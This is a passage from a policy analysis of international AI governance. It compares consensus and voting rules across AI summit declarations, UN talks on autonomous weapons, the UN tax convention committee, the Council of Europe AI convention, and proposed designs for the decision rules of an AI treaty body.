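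In the same week, France also presented a declaration on protecting children from AI, which dozens of countries signed, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). France's other text got nine signatures. Hosts seem to face a choice between a strong text and a long list of signatories. The comparison is imperfect because few governments want to be seen refusing to protect children, and France may have invited fewer governments to discuss frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

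### What the signatories had to do

None of the four summit declarations is legally binding, and none set up a body to monitor compliance. The EU classified the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument" before it had seen a draft. In the New Delhi declaration, governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects, such as a shared library of AI safety tools, so it is hard to see how a government could violate it. Agence France-Presse found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

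Governments did keep some of their earlier promises. At Bletchley they agreed to meet again in 2024 and to support shared research on the risks of frontier AI. They then met in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that they resolved there to support further reports on those risks, with the next due before the Paris summit. An international group of scientists published that report in January 2025. These promises were easy to keep because they didn't require anyone to restrict an AI developer.

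The most demanding promise was made in Seoul. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, 27 countries and the EU committed to developing shared thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Although 21 of the 27 countries signed the Paris statement, it contains no thresholds and does not mention the promise to develop them. It only notes the "voluntary commitments" made at the earlier summits. The New Delhi declaration does not mention thresholds either.

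Companies were easier to hold to account than governments. Sixteen AI developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, so anyone could check whether each one had met the deadline. Outside researchers kept lists, which showed that some had missed it. Governments were jointly responsible for proposing the thresholds, so none could be singled out for failing to do so.

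The Paris declaration of November 2026 shares part of this weakness. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. The complaint is fair, because developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and the shared repository of test results has no deadline. But the commitment on shutdown mechanisms is specific enough for a regulator or an employee to notice if a company ignores it.

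Signatures can also lose their meaning without anyone withdrawing them. The British government's page on the Bletchley Declaration, last updated on 13 February 2025, two days after the Paris summit, still lists the United States. Opt-in declarations have no exit procedure, and a new government has little reason to ask for one when it can disregard the text. The climate treaty requires its Parties to report their emissions regularly, so other governments can see who has stopped trying to cut them, but the AI declarations have no equivalent requirement.

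### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates in July 2026, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Rösti wants the summit to deal with the participation of all countries, including developing ones, and to connect rulemaking more closely with science and practical uses.

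In August the government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of carrying out its plans. It intends to spend almost 6 million Swiss francs on organising the summit, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports. Rösti told a technology forum in September that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

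By early December Switzerland did not appear to have announced who would draft a declaration, or whether there would be one. This is not late, since EU governments began discussing the Paris and New Delhi texts only four or five weeks before those summits. The same timing for Geneva would mean starting in the middle of May 2027. A government that wants to influence the text should probably approach the Swiss well before then, while they are still choosing the summit's themes.

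The Swiss will have to choose between a strong text and a long list of signatories, and relations between the United States and China may make that choice harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes those relations after the meetings of mid-2026. Repeating the New Delhi approach would probably secure both countries' signatures again, but on a text that requires nothing of either.

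The Geneva summit could instead issue more than one text, as Seoul did. Every participant could sign a general declaration, and willing governments could also sign a short list of commitments, each with a date and a named government responsible for it. The November declaration, which nine governments already support, would be a reasonable starting point. A reluctant state could only decline to sign the stricter list, whereas under consensus it could block the list to avoid looking bad beside those that accepted it. The risk is that the general declaration would get most of the attention and governments would treat signing it as enough.

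## AI decisions in UN bodies, with and without a vote

The UN has dealt with autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, in two forums with different decision rules. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) meet in Geneva and decide by consensus, while the UN General Assembly in New York votes. The subject and most of the governments are the same, so the two records allow a nearly controlled comparison of the rules.

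The two bodies differ in other ways too. The CCW has 128 parties, while the Assembly has 193 members. CCW delegates were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, while the Assembly was adopting resolutions, which are easier to support because they bind nobody.

### Expert talks in Geneva since 2014

The CCW dates from 1980. Its five protocols restrict particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that accept it. A single objection can block any agreement among the parties, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

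In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons, which took place over the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then took over. Despite its name, it consists of government delegations, and every party can take part. Its instructions have changed slowly. In 2021 they were to "elaborate, by consensus" possible measures, according to the group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). In 2023 the parties asked for elements of an "instrument", a diplomatic word for a text that may or may not be legally binding, and did not specify which.

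The group made progress on a definition, without which states can hardly restrict these weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target on its own. But delegations accepted each paragraph only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state could accept the definition in one session and withdraw its agreement in the next because it disliked another paragraph. A working paper for the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW (2025) argued that the draft, though unfinished, was already "a sufficient basis" for the group to fulfil its mandate.

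The group's last session under that mandate ended in September 2026. Le Poidevin reported on the final day that agreement was in doubt (*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, 2026). The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to a preparatory meeting. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, complained that American, Russian and allied delegations had tried to weaken the report (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Lex International, a Geneva organisation that funds work on such issues, also named India and Israel as leading opponents of treaty negotiations.

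### Stopping a meeting before it starts

Russia has also slowed the talks through procedural objections. In November 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted the role of observers. The parties met informally instead (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). A year later the annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament conferences. Delegates skipped the general debate, adopted the final report and set the dates for 2026.

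The same dispute returned at the CCW's review conference, which the parties hold about every five years and which opened on 16 November 2026. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) predicted that Russia would object to letting observer organisations speak. The EU is an observer because it is not a party to the CCW. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day.

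A procedural objection lets a holdout government use up the time in which others might build support for a text, without having to publicly defend the weapons it wants to keep. The climate talks are less exposed to this tactic, because the COP applies its draft rules each year without asking every Party to confirm them.

### The review conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to their proposal. Løvold, who writes for a Lex International newsletter, clearly favours a treaty, but other reports confirm the outcome.

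| Stage | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, and in later drafts an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
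| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version. The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

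Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. It argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most other governments replied that nobody had written the existing laws with automated targeting in mind.

Russia and the United States both opposed a treaty mandate, but the evidence against Russia is stronger. In Løvold's account of the last hours, Russia refused the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Nobody can tell whether the United States would have refused them alone, because Russia's refusal was enough. When two states want the same words removed, one can let the other object and take most of the blame.

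The supporters of a treaty in Geneva behaved quite differently from the EU in Antalya, which rejected a diluted text outright the next day. One likely reason is that a holdout can extract more from states that fear ending up with nothing. The expert group's three-year mandate was ending in Geneva, so without a decision the group might have had no task. In Antalya, the Dubai agreement stayed in force whatever happened to the new text.

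Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward" and said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. He has a point, since the group had previously worked only on measures or elements and must now draft an instrument. Changing "negotiate" to "elaborate" may not make much difference to two years of drafting. Dropping the protocol and the prohibitions was a greater loss, because delegations can now spend those two years arguing about what kind of text they are writing. They will then need consensus again to adopt it.

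A two-thirds voting rule would probably have started treaty negotiations in Geneva. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, Jurist reports. If all 98 were parties, they made up 77% of the 128 parties and exceeded both the 86 votes needed for two-thirds and the 96 needed for three-fourths. The case is much stronger than the one for a vote on fossil fuels in the climate talks, where the largest documented group had 82 of 198 Parties. But being open to negotiations is weaker than promising a vote, and the United States showed in the shipping talks that it can undo a majority.

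### Three years of votes in New York

The General Assembly routinely votes on disarmament. Its First Committee, which prepares the resolutions, put 49 of its 63 texts to a recorded vote in 2025, according to the United Nations. Each member has one vote, and abstentions don't count towards the majority.

The Assembly has adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons every year from 2023 to 2025.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
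|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali and Russia |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea and Russia |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Six states, including Israel, Russia and the United States |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations, and the 2025 figures come from the UN library's record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

Small changes in the number of supporters mean little, because they depend partly on which delegations are present. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* notes that five states, including Botswana and Grenada, added their votes between the committee stage and the final vote in 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the committee total for 2025, and support reached 164 in the full Assembly a few weeks later. The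 October 2026 vote was also at the committee stage, so its total of 163, reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, should be compared with the 156 of the 2025 committee vote.

The important change among the opponents was the addition of the United States, which voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions but against the 2025 one, after a change of government. This was visible in the public voting record a year before the Geneva conference.

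The resolutions had some effects. The first asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views in a report, and the second set up two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, open to states that had never joined the CCW. The chair of the expert group briefed those consultations (in den Bosch, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). But in the third, the Assembly called on the CCW to complete its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly, which votes, therefore returned the question to a body that decides by consensus, where a single state could stop it.

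The Assembly could have opened treaty negotiations itself by a simple or two-thirds majority. Its members have not done so, and the 164 votes do not prove that they would, because a government can vote for more talks in Geneva without wanting a treaty that leaves out the United States and Russia. Many supporters of a treaty also stayed with the CCW because it includes most of the main military powers.

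### Civilian AI in the General Assembly

The General Assembly's decisions on non-military AI began with broad agreement. In March 2024 it adopted a US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. Each country supported the other's resolution, and neither went to a vote.

A government that objects to such a text in the Assembly can only demand a vote, which it will usually lose. In September 2024, for example, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved not to consider the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the pact without a vote. The Global Digital Compact, annexed to the pact,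 contained a promise to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting on how to govern it. In the CCW, by contrast, Russia changed the outcome by objecting to one verb.

The Assembly kept that promise in August 2025 by creating two bodies in a resolution it also adopted without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. They are to summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report that does not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others. The resolution covers only non-military uses, so neither body can deal with autonomous weapons.

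Choosing the panel's members did require a vote. On 13 February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 experts whom the Secretary-General had proposed. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Russia and China voted in favour, as did most American allies.

This is the clearest case in which the voting rule changed a result. If the appointments had required consensus, the United States could have left the panel without members six months after allowing its creation. Holding the vote over American opposition was also fairly safe, because the panel's 40 members, two of them American, can review published research without a government's permission.

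The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first session for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027, and provided for two co-chairs to summarise the discussions. Governments do not have to approve the summary line by line, so a dispute over one word cannot hold up the meeting, as it did with the CCW's mandate. But a government can reject anything in the summary on the grounds that it never agreed to it. The co-chairs are also to look for "common understandings" among governments in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact, and the difficulty of getting governments to agree will return then.

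### Whether voting gets things done

The Assembly, which can vote, has adopted one text after another, while the CCW, which works by consensus, negotiated until 3:30 a.m. to agree on a verb. Whether this contrast shows that voting works better depends on whether states want to adopt a text, establish an institution, or change how the states that build the systems behave.

Voting helps most in getting texts adopted. The autonomous weapons resolutions won over 95% of the vote, excluding abstentions, so no plausible coalition could have stopped them. They did so well partly because their content was mild, but under a consensus rule Russia would have blocked even these texts.

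Votes can also create institutions if the majority can pay for them and do the work. The members created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus, though the possibility of a vote may have discouraged objections in 2025. The 2026 vote only protected the panel. The panel still depends on information from AI companies, most of them in the country that voted against it, and a UN vote cannot make those companies give it access to their laboratories.

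So far, none of these decisions appears to have changed how the states building the systems behave. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already been used in war to a limited extent, according to ABC News. The United States, which has some of the most advanced programmes, went from supporting the resolutions to opposing them. Its own military policy on autonomous weapons dates from 2012, before the CCW talks began.

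An even plainer example is the December 2025 resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear weapons command systems. It passed by 118 votes to 9. The United Nations lists France, Israel, North Korea and Russia among those against, so at least four of the nine nuclear-armed states whose command systems it concerns rejected it. At least 113 of the 118 votes in favour therefore came from states without nuclear weapons.

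A resolution might slowly influence officers, engineers or buyers of weapons in ways that are hard to see after three years. But the CCW, which works by consensus, has not restricted a single autonomous weapon in more than a decade of talks, so its defenders cannot claim that patient negotiation has produced restraint where votes failed.

### The defence of consensus in arms control

Military powers have a serious argument for consensus all the same. It has three premises and a conclusion:

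1. A rule on a weapon reduces harm only if the states that would otherwise build and use the weapon follow it.
2. Those states follow only rules that they have accepted.
3. Consensus ensures that they have accepted the rule.
4. Arms control should therefore proceed by consensus.

A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so a state does not need consensus to protect itself from unwanted legal duties. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol and then stayed out. A veto lets it block a standard that others might use to judge its weapons, or that its customers and partners might adopt.

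The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence for the argument. The parties agreed on it by consensus in 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted it. But blinding lasers offered only a modest military advantage, while autonomy could improve almost every kind of weapon, so the major powers have much more to lose from restricting it.

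The first premise is mostly right, though it overlooks states that buy weapons, supply parts or host foreign forces. These states can make a weapon harder to sell and use even if the country that builds it does not consent. The second premise is too strong. In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning nuclear tests in the Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has never entered into force, because a list of states that includes India and the United States must ratify it first. Yet over the next 25 years only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons. The United States and China refrained, although they had only signed the treaty and not ratified it.

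That vote worked because the main nuclear powers were in the majority and wanted the treaty, so it bypassed a holdout without overruling the states whose restraint mattered most. In 2017 a UN conference adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons by 122 votes to 1. The nuclear-armed states had stayed away, and none has joined the treaty or given up its weapons. Comparing the two treaties suggests that states' conduct depends much more on who is in the majority than on whether there was a vote.

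The third premise is the weakest, because a state can let a text pass and never ratify it, or ratify it and cheat. Consensus also guarantees acceptance only if the talks produce a treaty, and the consensus forum in Geneva has not produced one. The fair comparison is therefore between a treaty without the great powers and more talks with them, though defenders of consensus tend to compare a treaty without the powers to a treaty with them. More talks are the better choice if the powers are moving towards a rule, but since 2024 the United States has moved away from one.

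The defence of consensus is much weaker when the decision is to collect evidence, appoint experts or hold a meeting. The vote of February 2026 is a good precedent for such decisions on AI more generally. Requiring consensus for these steps would give a government power over what others may learn, as well as over its own obligations.

Supporters of a weapons treaty may have to decide how to proceed in 2028, when the expert group's new mandate ends. If Russia or the United States blocks a protocol again, supporters could take the draft to the General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban treaty in 1996. They would probably have the votes, but with the United States, Russia and Israel opposed, the result would look more like the 2017 nuclear ban than the test ban. Its value would come from what the states that joined could do together, such as refusing to buy these weapons or export parts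 for them.

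## Choosing the decision rule of an AI treaty body

The climate convention left its voting rule to be agreed later by consensus, and the parties never agreed on one. Negotiators of an AI treaty can avoid this by writing the majorities required for decisions into the treaty. Governments would accept those majorities by ratifying it, and no member could block the voting rule afterwards.

Some governments may not join a treaty that includes a two-thirds vote from the start. In the example of the ten states and their AI accident reports, the state with the large developer might stay out. The other nine would lose its reports, but they could adopt reporting rules for themselves.

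A default rule would have smaller drawbacks. The treaty could let the first meeting choose its own rules, but allow decisions by a two-thirds vote as a last resort if it has not done so within a year. States that dislike voting would then have a reason to bargain, because delay would no longer prevent it.

### How the UN tax talks got a voting rule

Since 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly has been negotiating a framework convention on international tax cooperation and two protocols. Until now the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, has mostly set the rules for taxing multinational companies, and many developing countries want the UN to set them. Debate over the decision rule dominated the committee's four-day opening session in New York, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025).

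The African Group wanted decisions by simple majority and the EU wanted consensus. China called for common ground between these "two extremes", and Norway and Mexico proposed consensus with a two-thirds vote as a fallback. On the last afternoon France, speaking also for four other European countries, moved that the committee decide only by consensus. Ghana asked for a vote, and the committee rejected the amendment by 98 votes to 42, with 10 abstentions. It then adopted the chair's compromise without objection. The rule works as follows:

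1. Members make every effort to reach consensus within the time available.
2. If they fail, the chair announces this on the recommendation of the Bureau, the committee's elected officers.
3. Two-thirds of the members present and voting can then decide a matter of substance in a protocol.
4. A simple majority can decide everything else, including the text of the convention and whether a matter is one of substance.

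The simple majority comes from the General Assembly's ordinary rules for its committees, which the decision recalls. The accountancy firm EY (2025) reads the decision the same way. The supporters of consensus did not win a two-thirds rule for every matter of substance, although some accounts, including the Bulletin's own introduction, describe one. The result is slightly odd, because a protocol needs the larger majority even though states may choose whether to join it.

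The committee succeeded where the first climate COP had failed largely because, without a deal on voting rules, it would have had to use the General Assembly's simple majority. The supporters of consensus therefore had to bargain, and they could not veto the outcome. At the COP, the lack of a deal left consensus in place, which suited the oil exporters. Negotiations on an AI treaty in a General Assembly committee would also start with a simple majority as the default.

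The United States walked out on the first afternoon, three days before the committee chose its voting rule. Its delegation said the convention's goals were inconsistent with American priorities, so the rule probably did not drive it away. The United States urged others to leave too, but none did, according to Eurodad's *An important step forward for UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2025). Japan dissociated itself from the voting rule and said it would reconsider taking part, and Israel refused to endorse the rule. Both were still arguing over the details of the draft in Nairobi in December 2026, according to a campaign group's running log, Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025). This is decent evidence that states will keep negotiating under a rule they dislike, but it does not show whether they will ratify the result.

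The talks have produced drafts at a steady pace. The UN released both protocols in July 2026 (EY, *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation*, 2026), and a revised convention followed on 16 November, two weeks before the Nairobi session (Center for Economic and Social Rights, *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*). *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) reports that three more sessions are due in 2027 and that the texts should reach the General Assembly that September.

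But the committee's rule applies only to the committee, and how the treaty's future governing body will make decisions is still in dispute. *Towards a UN Framework Convention on Tax Cooperation* (Hongler, 2025) found that the first draft did not address crucial institutional questions. The South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, wants a simple majority for decisions, amendments and new protocols (*SC Inputs on Workstream I*, 2026). In Nairobi, Ireland asked for broad-based consensus on behalf of the EU's 27 members. The tax negotiators could therefore still repeat the climate convention's error, but no single state can force them to, because a simple majority can adopt the article on voting. If outvoted, rich countries could stay out of the treaty, and they are home to many of the companies that developing countries hope to tax.

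In *Borrowing the Rulebook*, an April 2026 paper for the German environmental organisation Germanwatch, Zaki, Wabnitz and Ryfisch apply lessons from three decades of climate negotiations to the tax treaty. They recommend consensus where possible and a majority vote where it fails. They wrongly assume that the committee's rule will bind the treaty's future Parties, but their advice does not depend on this. They warn against frequent decisions by slim majorities, because a measure such as a global minimum tax works only if nearly every country adopts it. They also warn that a convention which leaves all its real duties to optional protocols may end up as an empty shell. Both warnings apply to AI. A limit on the most dangerous systems would also need wide adoption, and negotiators who want the United States and China as members will be tempted to put such a limit in a protocol that neither has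 to join.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI repeats, almost exactly, the climate convention's clause on adopting rules of procedure. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Parties agree to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 23 creates a Conference of the Parties and requires it to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the treaty entering into force. The article sets no majority for ordinary decisions and no default if the twelve months pass without agreement, so one Party could block the conference from ever adopting a voting rule.

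The conference's decision rule matters less than the one in the climate talks because the conference mainly exchanges information and recommends how to interpret and apply the convention, and it cannot make any party's duties stricter.

Changing those duties is harder still. Under Article 28, a proposed amendment goes to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states. If the committee approves it, the amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it, so a Party can block the change by never replying. By comparison, an amendment to the climate convention takes effect once three-fourths of the Parties have ratified it, and it applies only to those that ratify.

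The convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. These conditions are easy to meet and give no great power a veto over the treaty's start, but they also allow it to start without any country that hosts a leading developer. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* noted in February 2025 that the United States had signed but its Senate had not approved the treaty. It also reported the view that China had stayed out to avoid Western-led norms. However, China took no part in the drafting, and a non-European state in that position can join only if every Party consents to inviting it.

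The American Senate did not act quickly on the treaty, even though a veto over every amendment should have made it safe for reluctant governments to join. The drafters may therefore have gained little extra participation in exchange for letting a single Party block any amendment.

### The two costs of a threshold

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard method for choosing how large a majority to require. If the required majority is low, a member runs a high risk that others will outvote it and impose something harmful. If it is high, agreement is slower and harder to reach, because each member whose vote is needed can hold out for a concession. The best majority for a given kind of decision minimizes the sum of these two costs. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026)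 describes a later version by the law professors Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, who call the first exploitation costs and the second decision costs.

To illustrate the method, suppose a treaty body has 20 member states, and the number of months it needs to reach agreement is 24 divided by the number of states needed to block a decision. If all 20 must agree, one state can block and agreement takes 24 months. If 14 must agree, blocking requires seven states and agreement takes about 3.4 months. A state's risk of losing a vote is at most the share of members that can be outvoted, which is 6 out of 20, or 30%, when 14 votes are enough. Suppose also that losing a vote on a technical update hurts a state as much as 10 months of delay, and losing one on a core duty hurts as much as 60 months.

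| Votes needed, out of 20 | Months to agree | Total cost, technical update | Total cost, core duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.4 | 6.9 | 29.4 |
| 14 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 16.8 |
| 18 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

The total burden is lowest with a majority of 14 votes for the technical update, just over two-thirds, and 18 votes for the core duty. Different invented numbers would change both thresholds. But if agreement becomes much harder to reach as the vote nears unanimity, the last one or two votes are rarely worth waiting for, even on important matters.

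The calculation assumes that every state is equally likely to lose. Buchanan and Tullock imagined people choosing a constitution without knowing which side of later disputes they would be on. Governments negotiating an AI treaty know more about which side they will be on. A government whose companies build the leading models can expect most strict rules to fall on those companies, so it will want decisions to require a larger majority than a government with no such companies will.

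### Members, inspections and core duties

Admitting a new member poses little risk to the others if members share only published guidance, but much more if membership gives access to confidential test results. An AI treaty could therefore be open to every state at the basic level and require a two-thirds vote for access to confidential material. Consensus would let one member keep out a rival for reasons unrelated to AI. China, for example, could veto Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced chips. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a useful safeguard. Two-thirds of its members can admit a newcomer, but, as Forethought notes, no existing member has to extend its obligations to that newcomer without its own consent.

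Delay is the main danger with inspections, because a developer that expects inspectors in three months can delete records or move a model elsewhere. Yet a government outvoted on an inspection must let foreigners into a laboratory that may hold commercial and military secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this by requiring a vote to stop a surprise inspection rather than to start one. When one member requests an inspection of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision.

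That rule makes it hard for governments to shield an ally from a surprise inspection, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, partly because the accused state could retaliate with a request of its own. An AI body would do better to inspect every laboratory above a certain size routinely, so that no one has to make an accusation. It would then need to vote only on unusual cases.

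Amending core duties should require the highest majority, but not unanimity. A government that opposes an amendment can decline to ratify it, so requiring unanimity would add delay and little protection. But some duties, such as a ban on training a dangerous kind of model, work only if every leading developer obeys them. The treaty could let amendments to these duties take effect only after all the states hosting those developers have ratified them. This would give the United States and China a veto, but only over amendments to duties that would fail without them.

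### Technical updates on the ozone model

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has separate procedures for updating a rule and for adding one. The Parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten or otherwise change the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of the Parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The adjustment binds every Party, including those that voted against it, six months after the UN notifies them, and no government has to ratify it.

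Adding a new chemical, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the Parties that ratify it. The Parties had to use this slower route in 2016, when they decided to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer.

The Parties have used adjustments to bring forward the phase-out of several groups of chemicals, always by consensus. The possibility of a vote helped, as did having chemical companies with substitutes to sell and expert panels that regularly told governments what was feasible.

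In an AI treaty, the adjustable part could be an annex listing the approved testing methods, the dangerous capabilities to test for, and the amount of computing power above which a developer must report a training run. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. A draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would require approval for training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. It would let the new organisation change that threshold later, because more efficient methods will let developers do more with less computing power.

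A majority could abuse this power. If it cut the reporting level to a thousandth of its previous value, a duty that had applied to a handful of companies might apply to thousands, including universities. The treaty could prevent this by limiting adjustments, for instance to a tenfold change in any one year. Opponents of the shipping rules needed only a simple majority to postpone the vote, so the treaty would also have to require the same two-thirds majority for postponing an adjustment as for adopting it.

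### Votes weighted by computing power

One way to reassure a powerful state is to give it more votes. A member then has a veto if all the other members combined have too few votes to reach the required majority. In a hypothetical body, state A holds 60% of the votes, state B holds 20%, and twenty other states hold 1% each.

| Votes of A, B and the others | Majority required | Votes available without A | Votes available without B | States with a veto |
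|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 20, 20 | Two-thirds | 40% | 80% | A |
| 60, 20, 20 | 81% | 40% | 80% | A and B |
| 60, 15, 25 | 81% | 40% | 85% | A |

Under a two-thirds majority rule, A can block any decision but B cannot, because A and the small states together hold 80%. Raising the threshold to 81% gives B a veto by one percentage point. No small state gains a veto, because the other members hold 99% without it. If B's share then falls to 15% and the small states' combined share rises to 25%, B loses its veto because the other members hold 85%.

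Computing power changes too fast to be a good basis for the weights, even though it roughly tracks a country's ability to train advanced models. Suppose the percentages in the first row are units of computing power, out of a world total of 100. B keeps its veto only while its 20 units are more than 19% of the total. If the small states together added about 5.3 units, B would lose its veto even though its own computing power hadn't changed. A few new data centres could add that much between one meeting and the next.

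B would foresee this and have a strong reason to build faster. The treaty would then reward the states that raced hardest, even though it was intended to slow the race. Members would also disagree about how to count, for example whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf belongs to the United States or to the country where it stands. A government that keeps its military computers secret would have to either disclose them or give up the votes they would bring.

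Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, had a milder version of this problem. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat tied each country's votes to its use of the system, measured at first by its telephone traffic. The United States began in 1964 with about 60% of the votes. The founders capped the total share of new members at 17% regardless of their traffic, which kept the American share above half. A later agreement, in force from 1973, limited the American share to 40% however much the country used the system.

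Fixed voting weights are stable, but they become outdated. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), changes to members' shares need 85% of the votes, and the United States is the only country with enough votes to block them alone, so it can prevent a reduction of its own share. Choosing fixed weights over weights based on where data centres are located would only replace one grievance with another.

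### Separate approval by groups of states

The original 1987 ozone treaty required the two-thirds majority for an adjustment to represent at least half of the Parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. In 1990 the Parties agreed to replace this weighted test with the separate majorities of developing and developed countries. The old test had an obvious flaw because it weighted countries by their consumption, which the treaty was supposed to reduce to almost nothing.

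Under separate approval, each state has one vote, and a decision needs enough support in each group and overall. If the small states in the hypothetical body doubled their computing power, B's position would not change, because B would still belong to a group and its vote would count the same.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, uses a more elaborate version. Its Council has four chambers: the four largest consumers of the relevant minerals, the four largest investors in seabed mining, four exporters, and developing states. A substantive decision needs two-thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it. The investors, for example, can block a decision if three of the four oppose it, but a tie does not count as opposition.

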